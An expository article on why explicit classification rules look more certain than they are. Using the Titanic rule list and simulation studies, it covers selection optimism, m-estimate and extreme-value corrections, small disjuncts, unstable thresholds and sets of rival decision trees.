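# Explicit classification rules: how certain they look, how reliable they are, and whether uncertainty annotations reduce over-trust

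## What a rule states and what it leaves out

A classification rule states that if certain conditions hold, then a case belongs to a certain class. For example, if a mushroom has a white veil and a foul odour, then it is poisonous. Experts have long written such rules by hand, and algorithms now also learn them by searching past cases with known outcomes for conditions that tend to go with one outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification for Rule-Based Models* (Kim, 2022) describes how companies use rules to detect fraud and approve loans because staff can read them, audit them and add their own knowledge to them. But because a rule is a short if-then sentence, it looks certain no matter how many exceptions the data behind it contain.

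Four lines about the Titanic are enough to see this. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, learned a list of rules from a data set that comes with the statistics language R. The R Project's *Survival of passengers on the Titanic* gives the class, sex, age group and fate of 2,201 people. With only the likelier outcome printed on each line, the list runs:

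```
if male and adult    then died
else if 3rd class    then died
else if 1st class    then survived
else                 survived
```

A reader starts at the top and stops at the first line that fits. A woman in third class is not an adult male, so she skips the first line and stops at the second, which predicts that she died. A boy in second class fits none of the earlier lines, so he gets the last one, which predicts that he survived.

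Letham and colleagues originally published this list with a probability of survival and its 95% interval in place of each label: 21% (19–23%) for adult males, 44% (38–51%) for women and children in third class, 96% (92–99%) for those in first class, and 88% (82–94%) for everyone else. The label "died" therefore covered both adult men, who were unlikely to survive, and women and children in third class, whose chances were nearly even. Because the interval for the second group extends past 50%, the data do not settle which label their line should carry.

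*The "Unusual Episode" and a Second Statistics Course* (Simonoff, 1997) tabulates the number of people in every group aboard, so readers can calculate how often each label is right.

| Line of the list | People covered | Survivors | Label | Label right for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult males | 1,667 | 338 | died | 80% |
| Others in 3rd class | 244 | 103 | died | 58% |
| Others in 1st class | 150 | 146 | survived | 97% |
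| Everyone else | 140 | 124 | survived | 89% |

The survival rates in these counts differ from the published probabilities by up to two points. Overall, the labels are right for 1,740 of the 2,201 people (79%), but they mark 441 of the 711 survivors as dead.

### The basic terms

A decision list is a set of rules in a fixed order, where the first rule whose conditions hold gives the prediction. A rule quoted on its own can therefore cover different cases than it does in the list. By itself, "If 3rd class, then died" applies to all 706 third-class passengers and is right for 75% of them. In the list, it applies only to the 244 not covered by the earlier rule for adult males, and it is right for 58% of those.

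A decision tree is a branching series of questions, and each route from the top question to an end point amounts to one rule. Letham and colleagues note that any tree can be written as a list of rules, and that a rule list is a tree that grows on only one side. Evidence about trees is therefore often relevant to lists too.

A rule's coverage is the number of training cases that meet its conditions. Much of the literature reports a closely related figure called "support", though some authors count only the covered cases that the rule classifies correctly. Training precision is the share of covered training cases that the rule classifies correctly; for the rule about adult males on the Titanic, it is 80%. Precision on new cases is the same share among covered cases that were not used to learn the rule. The rule's optimism is its training precision minus its precision on new cases.

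The distinction matters little for the Titanic list, which describes a single past event. Letham and colleagues built their medical list from the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), 14% of whom had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. Here the distinction matters a great deal, because a doctor would use the list on new patients who are not in the training data. Kim adds that a measured precision holds only as long as the new cases come from the same kind of population as the old ones.

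Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability turn out as predicted. Calibrated probabilities can still fail to distinguish between cases. For example, 32% of the people aboard the Titanic survived, so a list that gave everyone a 32% chance of survival would be perfectly calibrated on the ship's records but would not show who was more likely to survive.

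The word "confidence" has three meanings in this subject. Papers on rule mining use it for training precision. In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases...* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018), "confidence = 90%" under a rule about poisonous mushrooms means that nine in ten of the mushrooms it covers are poisonous. In everyday speech, confidence is how sure a person feels. In statistics, it is the level of an interval, the "95%" in "95% confidence interval", which describes how reliably the method captures the true value, not how often the rule is right. All three can apply to the same rule. For example, a rule with 80% confidence, learned from 100 cases, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%, and a doctor reading it may feel 99% confident. "Training precision", "sureness" and "interval level" are less ambiguous names.

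### Three places of false certainty

A rule most visibly leaves out uncertainty in its conclusion, which it states without qualification. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, computes a probability before converting it into a class, so the probability is available to anyone who wants it. Kim points out that a rule gives a yes or no directly and contains nothing that could indicate doubt. The obvious fix is to add a probability to the rule, as Letham and colleagues did.

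That only partly fixes the problem, because everyone covered by a rule gets the same number. In Simonoff's table, 33% of the adult men in first class survived, 8% of those in second, 16% of those in third and 22% of the crew. Three of these four rates lie outside the published interval of 19% to 23%. The interval is correct for the average over all adult men, and it is narrow because there were so many of them. But a second-class passenger who took it as the rate for men like himself would have greatly overestimated his chances.

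Sharp thresholds are a separate problem. The data that Letham and colleagues used do not show the age cut-off, because the passengers had already been divided into adults and children. Another version of the records, the R Project's *Titanic data with passenger names and other details removed*, gives ages in years for 1,046 passengers and leaves out the crew. A guide to a tree-drawing package on CRAN, the archive of add-ons for R, shows a tree grown from these data that separates males at the age of nine and a half. A boy just under that age with fewer than three siblings aboard gets an 89% chance of survival, and a boy just over it gets 17%. It is implausible that a real boy's chances fell by 72 points in a week. A tree with more branches from the same data, in test output from the R Project (2025), divides third-class women with fewer than three siblings or spouses aboard by age. It gives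 a 39% chance to those between 16.5 and 21.5 years and 38% to those of 27.5 and over, but about 60% or better to those in between. Read as rules, the tree predicts that a woman of 20 died, a woman of 24 survived and a woman of 30 died.

Thresholds in medical rules look more sensible, which may make them harder to question. The last two lines of Letham and colleagues' stroke list give patients with none of the listed conditions a yearly risk of 4.6% (3.9–5.4%) up to age 70 and 8.7% (7.9–9.6%) after it. The algorithm could split age only at 50, 60, 70 or 80. The risk presumably rises more smoothly with age, and 70 was the most useful of those four cuts, but the wide gap between the intervals makes the step look like a finding. CHADS₂, a points score that doctors already use for the same patients, adds its point for age at 75, and a later version adds one from 65.

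Third, a rule does not show that other rules could have been chosen in its place. Letham and colleagues call their Titanic list "possibly one of many such lists". A much simpler rule predicts that males died and everyone else survived. By Simonoff's counts, it is right for 1,708 people, or 78%, compared with 1,740 for the four-line list. The two disagree about 212 people. Sixteen are boys in first and second class, all counted as survivors, and the longer list is right about all of them. The other 196 are the women and girls in third class. The longer list predicts that they died, which is right for 106, and the simpler rule predicts that they survived, which is right for 90. Their prediction therefore depends on which of two nearly equally accurate models was published, though either would seem to give a clear reason for it.

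Such rivals differ by varying amounts in practice. Letham and colleagues describe decision trees as notorious for changing entirely after small changes in the training data, but the five stroke lists they learned from different portions of their records shared many conditions. *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (2024) reports similar stability on a data set about incomes, where lists learned from random samples either matched the best list or replaced one feature with a reasonable alternative, such as youth or short working hours. This result is reassuring about accuracy, but less so for someone who wants to know why the model predicts a low income, because replacing the feature changes the explanation.

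Committing to one list can also reduce accuracy somewhat. In the stroke data, when a patient who went on to have a stroke was compared with one who did not, the single list ranked the first patient higher 75.6% of the time. Letham and colleagues raised this to 77.5% by averaging the predictions of many plausible lists, but nobody could read the resulting model.

The intervals in the published Titanic list express uncertainty only about the conclusions. They are computed from the numbers of survivors and dead among the passengers each line covers, taking the line itself as given. They don't include uncertainty about where to put a threshold or whether a different list would have done as well.

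### Variation and ignorance

Even within a single rule, the probability and its interval measure different things. The rule for women and children in third class gives a 44% (38–51%) probability of survival. The 44% reflects variation among the people covered, since somewhat more of them died than lived and the rule's conditions don't distinguish the two groups. The interval reflects uncertainty about the rate itself, because about 240 people are too few to estimate it precisely. Data on ten times as many passengers would narrow the interval but leave the estimate at roughly 44%. Reducing the variation would require better conditions, such as the location of a passenger's cabin.

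Kim uses a biased coin to explain the difference between variation and ignorance. A fixed rule gets each prediction wrong with some probability, like a coin that lands on "error" with a certain frequency. Variation (aleatory uncertainty) is what remains when that frequency is known exactly, while ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) is not knowing the frequency. Kim concedes that the coin is partly a fiction. Where the same inputs always lead to the same outcome, a rule is simply right or wrong about each case, and an error rate between 0 and 1 is better understood as a degree of belief.

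Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018) make the same distinction in *RuleMatrix*, a visual display of rules for experts outside computing, which is meant to show whether each rule separates the classes and how much data supports it. Psychologists call these the strength and the weight of evidence. Kliegr and colleagues illustrate the difference with two invented rules about films. Films released in 2006 in English make up 10% of the collection, and 80% of them have a good rating. Films released in 2006 by a certain director make up only 1%, and 90% of them have a good rating. If the collection holds 1,000 films, that is 80 out of 100 against 9 out of 10. A standard 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87% for the English-language rule and from about 60% to 98% for the director's, so the director's rule may well be the worse one despite its higher percentage.

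In an extreme case from the Titanic records, all six children in first class are counted as saved, so the rule "if child and 1st class, then survived" has a training precision of 100%. According to a note beneath the tables in the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Lost and saved, by group*, one of the six, Lorraine Allison, actually died. Correcting that one record lowers the precision to 83%. Readers who saw "6 out of 6" might have expected such a change, but "100%" doesn't show how few children the rule is based on.

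### What an annotation would have to achieve

An uncertainty annotation is an addition to a rule or its prediction that indicates how far one can rely on it, such as a probability, an interval, a count or a set of possible classes. The case for annotations rests on the claim that readers trust bare rules too much and that annotations correct this. Kliegr and colleagues argue that a rule should seem as plausible to its reader as the data make it. Over-trust is the belief that a rule or model is more likely to be right than it is, while over-reliance is the behaviour of following a rule in cases where it is wrong.

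A person can over-rely on a rule without over-trusting it. Suppose a two-class rule is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a person knows this and has no other information. Their best policy is to follow the rule every time. They will then make 80 correct decisions and 20 wrong ones. The 20 wrong decisions count as over-reliance, but the person has not over-trusted the rule, because they knew how accurate it was.

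Someone who knows something about the cases might reverse 15 of the same rule's 20 errors, but also 10 of its 80 correct calls, which leaves 80 + 15 − 10 = 85 correct decisions. Someone who is merely suspicious of rules in general might reverse a fifth of the calls at random. On average, that undoes 16 correct calls and repairs 4 errors, which leaves 68 correct decisions. In general, if a rule is right with probability *p* and a person reverses a share *r* of its calls without regard to the case, the expected accuracy is *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*, which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is above one half.

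Reversing at random also gives a false impression of progress. A person who does this follows 16 errors, compared with 20 for someone who always complies, so over-reliance has fallen, and a questionnaire would presumably show that trust has fallen too. But this person makes only 68 correct decisions, compared with 85 for the person who doubts selectively.

When a rule predicts whichever of two classes is more common among the cases it covers, the stated probability that it is right is at least one half, so a reader who has only that number has no reason to reverse the label. The number is still useful because it shows how much contrary evidence would justify a reversal. For example, a third-class woman and an adult man are both labelled "died", but their survival rates are 44% and 21%. For the woman, a fact that is 1.3 times as common among survivors as among the dead is enough to make "survived"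 more likely. For the man, the fact would have to be nearly four times as common.

When cases can be handed to someone else, estimated error rates can also help decide which ones. Kim uses them to build a classifier that abstains when its rule is about as likely to be wrong as right, or when it has seen too few similar cases to tell. The classifier decides fewer cases but is more accurate on those it does decide. A human reader has to choose which cases to hand over unaided, from a percentage or a bracket on the page. If an experimenter reports only that readers trusted the annotated rules less, the readers' accuracy may have risen from 80 to 85 percent or fallen from 80 to 68 percent.

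## Theory and simulation: why learned rules look better than they are

An algorithm that learns rules scores many candidates on the same past cases and keeps the one with the highest score. A high score usually reflects some merit and some luck, and the highest score tends to reflect a lot of both. The luck does not carry over to new cases, so the chosen rule does worse on them. This selection effect makes the chosen rule look better than it is, even when every score is calculated correctly.

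### Picking the luckiest rule

Suppose two classes are equally common and a rule's conditions are unrelated to class. The rule then has a 50% chance of being right on each case it covers. If it covers ten cases, the chance that it is right on all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Someone who wrote down this one rule in advance and then saw it get all ten right would have good reason to believe in it. But an algorithm that tries 1,000 such rules, all independent, has a chance of 1 − (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%, of finding at least one that is right on all ten. If it doesn't, the best rule is almost certainly right on nine. The best rule's training precision therefore averages 96%, although it will be right on only half of new cases.

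The best rule's apparent accuracy depends on the number of candidates and how many cases each one covers. The better of just two useless rules averages 59% on ten cases. If each of the 1,000 rules covered 100 cases instead of ten, the best would typically reach only about 66%.

Jensen and Cohen (2000) gave the general account of this problem, which statisticians call multiple comparisons. A rule's score on the training data can be written as *q* + *ε*, where *q* is its true quality and *ε* is an error due to chance. For a rule chosen in advance, the error averages zero. But an algorithm picks the rule with the highest score, which favors rules with positive errors, so the chosen rule's error averages more than zero. Jensen and Cohen traced three known faults of learning algorithms to this mechanism: choosing the wrong attributes, fitting noise, and sometimes finding worse models by searching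 harder.

Real candidate rules are not independent, because many cover the same cases. If two useless rules predict the same class, cover ten cases each and share nine of them, the chance that at least one is perfect is 1.5 in 1,024. If they shared none, it would be almost 2 in 1,024, so the second rule adds only half as much as an independent one would. For 1,000 overlapping rules that all predict the same class, 62% is therefore an upper limit on the chance that at least one is perfect, and the real chance may be much lower. It is hard to work out how many independent rules an overlapping set is equivalent to.

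Luck also inflates the scores of rules that have some merit. Možina, Demšar and colleagues (2018), in *Extreme value correction*, generated 100 cases with 1,000 yes/no attributes, each of which made a rule with a true precision of 70%. The best-looking rule in their sample was right on 44 of the 50 cases it covered, so its training precision was 88%, 18 percentage points too high. In another experiment, they made one attribute informative and the rest useless. When the informative attribute was strong enough, it produced the best-scoring rule, and the score was close to its true value. Scores are therefore most inflated when many candidate rules are about equally good, which is also when a data set has many rival rules.

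Adding conditions to a rule makes the problem worse because there are more rules to choose from and each covers fewer cases. The table shows this for ten yes/no attributes and 1,024 cases, one for each combination of values. In this example, the attributes don't help predict the class, the classes are equally common, and every rule predicts the same class.

| Conditions in the rule | Possible rules | Cases each covers | Perfect rules expected by luck |
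|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 512 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 960 | 128 | almost 0 |
| 5 | 8,064 | 32 | almost 0 |
| 6 | 13,440 | 16 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 15,360 | 8 | 60 |
| 8 | 11,520 | 4 | 720 |

A rule with all ten conditions covers a single case, so its training precision is 100% whenever that case belongs to the predicted class. An algorithm that optimizes only training precision, with no limit on the number of conditions, can therefore always reach 100%.

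One traditional remedy is the Bonferroni adjustment, which requires stronger evidence for each candidate in proportion to the number tested. Jensen (1997), in *Adjusting for Multiple Testing in Decision Tree Pruning*, used it to decide which branches of a decision tree to cut and reported better models, which supports the view that multiple comparisons are an important cause of overfitting (fitting a model to noise). But as Možina and colleagues point out, the adjustment becomes too strict when candidates overlap, and a search through millions of rules could leave none that passes. The adjustment also tests only whether a rule could be a product of chance, while a reader needs to know how often the rule will be right.

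### A simulation with known answers

With real data, nobody knows a rule's true precision. For *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It* (2006), Možina, Demšar and colleagues therefore generated 300 artificial data sets. Each had ten yes/no attributes and 1,024 cases, as in the table above. Five attributes had nothing to do with the class. For each of the 32 combinations of the other five, they drew a class probability at random, and they then assigned classes to the cases according to these probabilities. They could then calculate any rule's true precision exactly.

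They learned one rule from each data set with a beam search, a common method that adds conditions one at a time and keeps only the few most promising rules at each step. When they used training precision to guide the search, it always found a rule that was right on every training case it covered. The true precision of these rules averaged 68%, so their average optimism was 32 points.

Every rule had the same perfect training precision, so this score could not distinguish good rules from bad ones. Its rank correlation with true precision was 0.00, where 1 means that two orderings agree fully and 0 means that they are unrelated. In a similar simulation, Možina and colleagues found that the true precision of such "perfect" rules was spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so a rule marked "100%" could have been right nearly always or only half the time.

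### Shrinking estimates towards the average

The usual remedy is to pull a rule's precision towards the overall frequency of the class it predicts, and to pull harder when the rule covers few cases. The m-estimate does this with the formula

(*s* + *m* × *p*) / (*n* + *m*)

where *n* is the rule's coverage, *s* is the number of covered cases it gets right, *p* is the share of the predicted class in the whole data set, and *m* sets the strength of the pull. The formula in effect adds *m* imaginary cases with the same mix of classes as the data as a whole. With *m* = 0, it gives the training precision. For a rule that is right on eight of ten cases when *p* is one half, it gives 75% with *m* = 2, 65% with *m* = 10 and 55% with *m* = 50. A rule that is right on 80 of 100 cases loses less and still gets 77% with *m* = 10.

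The simpler Laplace estimate adds one imaginary case to each class. With two classes, it is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), which is the m-estimate with *m* = 2 and *p* = 1/2. The Titanic rule about first-class children had a training precision of 100% on six cases, and its Laplace estimate is 88%.

Možina and colleagues repeated their simulation using the m-estimate instead of training precision, both to guide the search and as the final estimate of each rule's precision.

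| *m* | Mean squared error | Rank correlation with the truth | Average true precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.00 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.54 | 68% |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.68 | 68% |
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.72 | 68% |
| 50 | 0.009 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.65 | 66% |

The square root of the mean squared error gives the typical gap between a rule's estimated and true precision. This gap fell from about 34 percentage points with *m* = 0 to about 9 with *m* = 50. With *m* = 2, which is close to the Laplace estimate, it was still 27 points. The benefit was almost entirely in the accuracy of the estimates, since the rules themselves hardly changed in quality and their average true precision stayed between 66% and 68%.

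Much of this improvement comes from lowering all the estimates. Subtracting 32 percentage points from every "perfect" rule would have reduced the squared error from 0.119 to about 0.017 (0.119 − 0.32²), nearly as low as the result for *m* = 20. But every rule would then have the same estimate, 68%, and a reader would still not know which ones to rely on. The m-estimate does better because its estimates partly follow the rules' true accuracy. Even so, Možina and colleagues found that it lowered the estimates by roughly the same amount for all rules, so they remained too high for bad rules and became too low for good ones.

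The formula also doesn't account for how many rules the algorithm tried. A rule that is right on eight of ten cases gets the same estimate whether it was the only candidate or the best of a million. There is also no agreed value for *m*. Možina and colleagues cite earlier work by Fürnkranz, where about 1.6 was best for estimating the precision of single rules, and by Janssen and Fürnkranz, where about 22 was best for classifying cases with a whole set of rules.

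### Correcting for the size of the search

Možina and colleagues instead proposed measuring how good the best rule looks when the data contain no real pattern. They illustrate the method with a data set of 20 cases, ten in each class. The algorithm finds a two-condition rule that covers ten cases and is right on eight, so its training precision is 80%.

**Step 1: measure how far the rule departs from chance.** The cases fall into four groups, since each is either covered or not and belongs to one class or the other. A useless rule would be expected to have five cases in each group, but the actual numbers are 8, 2, 2 and 8. The likelihood ratio statistic compares the two sets of numbers. It takes each actual number times the logarithm of actual over expected, adds up the results and doubles the total:

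2 × [8 ln(8/5) + 2 ln(2/5) + 2 ln(2/5) + 8 ln(8/5)] ≈ 7.7

The method uses this statistic because luck affects precision by different amounts depending on coverage. For a useless rule, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, regardless of coverage, so a useless rule chosen in advance would score 7.7 or more only about 0.6% of the time.

In step 2, the algorithm shuffles the class labels among the cases, which destroys any real connection between the attributes and the classes. It then searches for the best rule and records its score. It repeats the shuffle and search about 100 times. The algorithm doesn't need to calculate the overlap between rules separately, because the shuffled data contain the same overlaps as the real data.

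The best scores follow a different distribution from ordinary scores, just as a river's yearly highs follow a different distribution from its daily levels. The chance that the best score stays below *x* is approximately exp(−exp(−(*x* − *μ*)/2)), where *μ* is larger for bigger searches. The example assumes that *μ* is 3 for rules with two conditions, so the best rule in shuffled data typically scores about 3.7.

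**Step 3: the chance of finding such a rule by luck.** With *μ* = 3, the chance that the best score reaches 7.7 is 1 − exp(−exp(−(7.7 − 3)/2)), or about 0.09. The search would therefore find a rule that scores this well in about one of every eleven meaningless data sets, 16 times the rate calculated for a single rule.

**Step 4** converts the probability of 0.09 back into a score for a single rule. On the chi-squared curve, a useless rule chosen in advance reaches a score of 2.9 with that probability, so a score of 7.7 after this search is only as surprising as 2.9 without a search.

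**Step 5: turn the score back into a precision.** If the rule still covers ten cases, a score of 2.9 corresponds to about 6.9 correct ones. The corrected precision is therefore about 0.69 instead of 0.80. (The paper prints 0.695, slightly more than its own formula gives.)

The result depends heavily on the size of the search. If *μ* were 10 instead of 3, meaningless data would produce a rule with a score of 7.7 about 96% of the time. The same rule, correct in eight of ten cases, would then have a corrected precision of about 0.51, barely above chance, while its Laplace estimate would still be 0.75.

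On the simulated data, the corrected estimates were considerably better than the best m-estimate at showing which rules were more reliable (a rank correlation with the truth of 0.83, compared with 0.72). They were also slightly closer to the truth on average, with a squared error of 0.007, compared with 0.009 for *m* = 50. The rules themselves still had an average true precision of 68%.

### Results on benchmark data

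Možina and colleagues also tested the correction on 25 data sets from a public collection that researchers use to compare learning algorithms. They learned rules from half of each data set and counted how often the rules were right on the other half. These selected results show the mean squared error of each kind of estimate, and the last row gives the average over all 25 data sets.

| Data set | Training precision | *m* = 2 | *m* = 50 | Extreme-value correction |
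|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima (diabetes) | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Adult (incomes) | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Zoo (kinds of animal) | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Car | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Titanic | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Mushroom | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Average of all 25 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The correction had the lowest error on 16 of the 25 data sets and tied for the lowest on three. On the other six, training precision or some value of *m* did better, though usually by only 0.01 or 0.02. The correction's main advantage was consistency. An *m* of 50 worked slightly better on the Pima data but very badly on the zoo data, where simple rules identify the animals almost without error and a strong pull towards the average makes good estimates worse.

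Training precision was already accurate for the Titanic and mushroom data, so the correction made the estimates very slightly worse. If the Titanic benchmark contains the same three attributes as the records described earlier (class, sex and age group), only 44 rules are possible, and with some 2,200 cases, chance probably has little effect on which rule looks best. The mushroom data have more attributes, but some rules separate poisonous from edible mushrooms almost perfectly, so the best rule's high training precision is probably not due to chance.

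The largest errors in the table may partly reflect how precision was measured. The "true" precision is itself an estimate, and it can be very rough for a rule that covers few test cases. This matters for the Pima data, where an error of 0.48, taken literally, means that the estimates typically missed by 69 points. A rule that covers only one test case has a measured precision of either 0% or 100%. If a set of rules with an estimated precision of 100% each covered one test case and were right half the time, their squared error would be 0.5, even though their average optimism was 50 points. The learning method may also have contributed, because Možina and colleagues drew their training samples with repetition, and several copies of the same case could make a rule look better supported than it was.

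The columns also describe different rules, since each estimate guided its own search. An estimate can therefore look more accurate partly because it leads the algorithm to broad rules, whose precision is easier to measure. Always predicting the most common class, with its overall frequency as the probability, would give a very low error but be useless. Možina and colleagues therefore checked how well the rules ranked cases. On the Pima data, the rules gave a case of the class in question a higher probability than another case 68% of the time with training precision and 76% with the correction. On a wine data set, this figure fell from 97% to 94%. Overall, they judged the ranking comparable to that of the other methods, so the lower errors did not come simply from making the rules uninformative.

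### The later version and its limits

In the 2018 version, Možina and colleagues added a step that doubles the probability from step 3. The likelihood ratio is high for any rule that departs far from chance, including one that is wrong unusually often. The algorithm discards rules that are wrong unusually often, so only half of the chi-squared curve applies. In the worked example, doubling raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.18 and lowers the corrected precision from 0.69 to 0.65. On new simulated data, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.89, compared with 0.79 for the best m-estimate, and the typical error was 7 points instead of 10.

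They also compared the method with six others on 39 real data sets. One of the six set aside 30% of the training cases and used them only to estimate precision. This avoids the selection effect, but it leaves fewer cases for learning and few for checking each rule. Another followed a suggestion by Domingos and made *m* larger for longer rules and bigger searches. They ranked all seven methods by the accuracy of their estimates, with 1 as the best. The extreme-value correction had the best average rank, 1.6, and the m-estimate with *m* = 22 was next at 3.3. The Domingos method averaged 4.1, setting cases aside averaged 4.6, and *m* = 2 came last at 5.6.

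The correction had less of an advantage in other respects. Its most highly rated rules were about as precise as those found by several other methods. A search guided by the uncorrected likelihood ratio ordered rules better, with an average rank of 2.2 compared with 3.1. Some corrected estimates were also still far off. For rules that identify bad credit risks in a German data set, the typical error was 16 points, down from 36 with *m* = 2. A lender who saw "75%" could still easily be using a rule that is right 60% of the time.

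Možina and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of accuracy may favour methods that find broad rules, and the correction did tend to produce shorter rules with higher coverage than most of the other methods. This is partly intended, since longer rules come from larger searches and need a larger correction. But it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better estimates rather than from rules that are easier to estimate.

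The optimism of single rules can also carry over to a model built from them. Možina and colleagues used learned rules as inputs to logistic regression. Fitting the regression to the same cases that had produced the rules gave poor probabilities, because the data had in effect been counted twice. The probabilities improved significantly when they used the corrected precisions to limit each rule's weight. Fitting the regression to separate cases worked less well than limiting the weights, apparently because the data sets were too small to divide. A more sophisticated model therefore does not remove the optimism if it is fitted to the same cases as the rules.

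Many algorithms remove the cases a rule covers before looking for the next one, so later searches have less data and fewer candidates than the first. Možina and colleagues computed the correction only once, from the full data set, and warned that it would therefore be too strict for later rules. In 2018, they instead kept all the cases and required each new rule to cover at least one that earlier rules had missed. The correction also compares rules only with others of the same length, though they report that allowing for comparisons between lengths makes little difference.

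The likelihood ratio and precision rank rules identically only when the rules cover the same number of cases. All rules of a given length covered the same number in the simulations, but they don't in real data, so the simulations tested the method under favourable conditions.

Shuffled data show how much luck inflates the best of many useless rules, but real candidates usually include some good ones. If one rule is far better than the rest, it needs little correction, and the method may lower its estimated precision too much. Možina and colleagues leave open whether resampling the actual data could measure optimism more directly. The corrected precision is also a single number, so even if it is right on average, it doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. An ordinary confidence interval would not account for the search, because it is computed as if the rule had been fixed in advance.

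## Retesting rules: other samples, other populations, actual use

Picking the best-scoring rule makes it look better than it is, and a test on new cases will reveal some of the difference. The new cases may be another sample from the same source, a sample from a different population, or people whose treatment now depends on the rule. A rule can pass a test on one kind of new case and fail on another, because new cases can differ from the old ones by more than chance.

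### Rules that cover few cases

Researchers call a rule that covers few training cases a small disjunct, because the rules for a class form a list of alternatives (a disjunction). Holte, Acker and Porter (1989), in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*, found that such rules are wrong on new cases much more often than rules with high coverage. Deleting all small disjuncts is a poor solution, because together they can cover a substantial share of cases.

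This problem does not show up in a model's overall accuracy. Suppose a broad rule covers 800 of 1,000 new cases and is wrong in 5% of them, while twenty narrow rules each cover ten cases and are wrong in 30% of them. The broad rule makes 40 errors and the narrow rules make 60, so the model is 90% accurate overall, but 60% of its errors fall on the 20% of cases that the narrow rules cover.

Weiss and Hirsh (2000), in *A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts*, measured this concentration on 30 benchmark data sets. They sorted each model's rules from smallest to largest coverage. If coverage made no difference, the smallest rules that produced 10% of the correct predictions would also produce about 10% of the errors. On most of the data sets, they produced more. Pruning, which removes conditions that seem to fit noise, spread the errors more evenly because broader rules took over the narrow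 rules' cases.

This kind of test shows that narrow rules are less reliable as a group, but it usually can't show which ones are bad. A rule that covers ten of 1,000 training cases will cover only about two or three of 250 test cases, so a sound rule about a rare disease and one that fit the training cases by chance may get the same test results.

### Why thresholds move

A rule such as "if over 70, then high risk" puts a sudden step where the risk probably rises gradually. Banerjee and McKeague (2007), in *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees*, worked out how precisely data can locate such a step. They fitted one average to the cases below a threshold and another to those above it, and defined the best threshold as the one with the smallest squared error. If the true curve is smooth, it passes halfway between the two averages at that threshold.

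This makes the threshold hard to find. Cases near it are about equally far from both averages, so moving them to the other side barely changes the fit. If the threshold shifts by a small distance *t*, the number of cases that change sides is proportional to *t*, and so is the average loss of fit per case moved. The fit therefore worsens in proportion to *t*². With *n* cases, chance variation in the fit is proportional to √(*t*/*n*). The data can rule out a shift only when the worsening exceeds this chance variation, which happens when *t* is larger than something proportional to 1/*n*^(1/3). Halving the error in a threshold thus takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times as many for an average.

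In one of Banerjee and McKeague's simulations, the outcome followed an S-shaped curve along a scale from 0 to 1, and the best threshold was 0.5. One of their more reliable methods gave 95% intervals for this threshold with an average length of 0.35 for 75 cases, 0.20 for 200 and 0.07 for 2,000. In practice, the intervals would probably be less reliable, because they were calculated from the curve's true slope and noise level, which an analyst would have to estimate.

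Banerjee and McKeague also applied their methods to phosphorus pollution in the Everglades, the wetlands of South Florida. Ecologists had used tree thresholds to find the concentration at which pollution upsets the ecosystem, and Florida was considering a legal limit of around 10 or 15 parts per billion. From 340 observations of bladderwort, a water plant, they estimated a threshold of 12.8 parts per billion. Their two narrower 95% intervals ran from 8.5 to 17.1 and from 7.1 to 26.1, too wide to show which limit was better. The fitted curve showed the plant declining fairly steadily, with no abrupt change near 12.8, so even a precise estimate would not have marked the point where damage begins.

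Some statistical methods assume that the outcome jumps at the threshold. A jump is much easier to locate, so these methods give misleadingly narrow intervals when the true curve is smooth. Resampling the data with replacement, a common way to measure uncertainty, also fails for these thresholds, but drawing smaller samples without replacement works.

The bladderwort outcome is a number of stems, but the same theory applies to yes/no outcomes. The theory covers only one threshold on one variable. Thresholds further down a tree are presumably even less certain, since they are based on fewer cases and depend on the earlier thresholds. An algorithm that can choose only among a few round numbers, like the one behind the stroke list, may return the same threshold from every sample partly because it has so few options.

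### Rival trees

Different samples can also lead an algorithm to different rules. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that lists every tree whose score is within a chosen percentage of the best. These trees form the "Rashomon set", and listing them shows how many good alternatives one data set allows. A tree's score is its error rate on the training data plus a small penalty for each leaf (an end point of the tree), so lower scores are better.

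The table gives approximate counts, calculated from the method's running times and the number of trees it found per second.

| Data set | Cases | Allowed distance from the best score | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 15% | 1 |
| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 10% | 21,000 |
| Credit risk | 10,459 | 10% | 81,000 |
| Repeat offending | 6,907 | 10% | 265,000 |
| Coffee-house coupons | 3,816 | 10% | 12 million |
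| Monk2 (an artificial benchmark) | 169 | 10% | 106 million |
| Restaurant coupons | 1,417 | 10% | 440 million |

For the data on repeat offending, Xin and colleagues also tried a smaller penalty and a distance of 15%, which gave about a trillion trees.

The distance used for these counts is relative to the best tree's score, so it allows more extra errors where prediction is difficult. If the best tree has a score of 0.35, a distance of 10% admits trees with up to 3.5 percentage points more errors. If the best score is 0.06, a distance of 15% is only 0.009, less than the penalty of 0.01 for a single extra leaf. This may partly explain why the voting data have only one tree. Trees that contain the same questions in a different order also count separately, even if they give everyone the same label, so the number of different sets of predictions may be much smaller than the number of trees.

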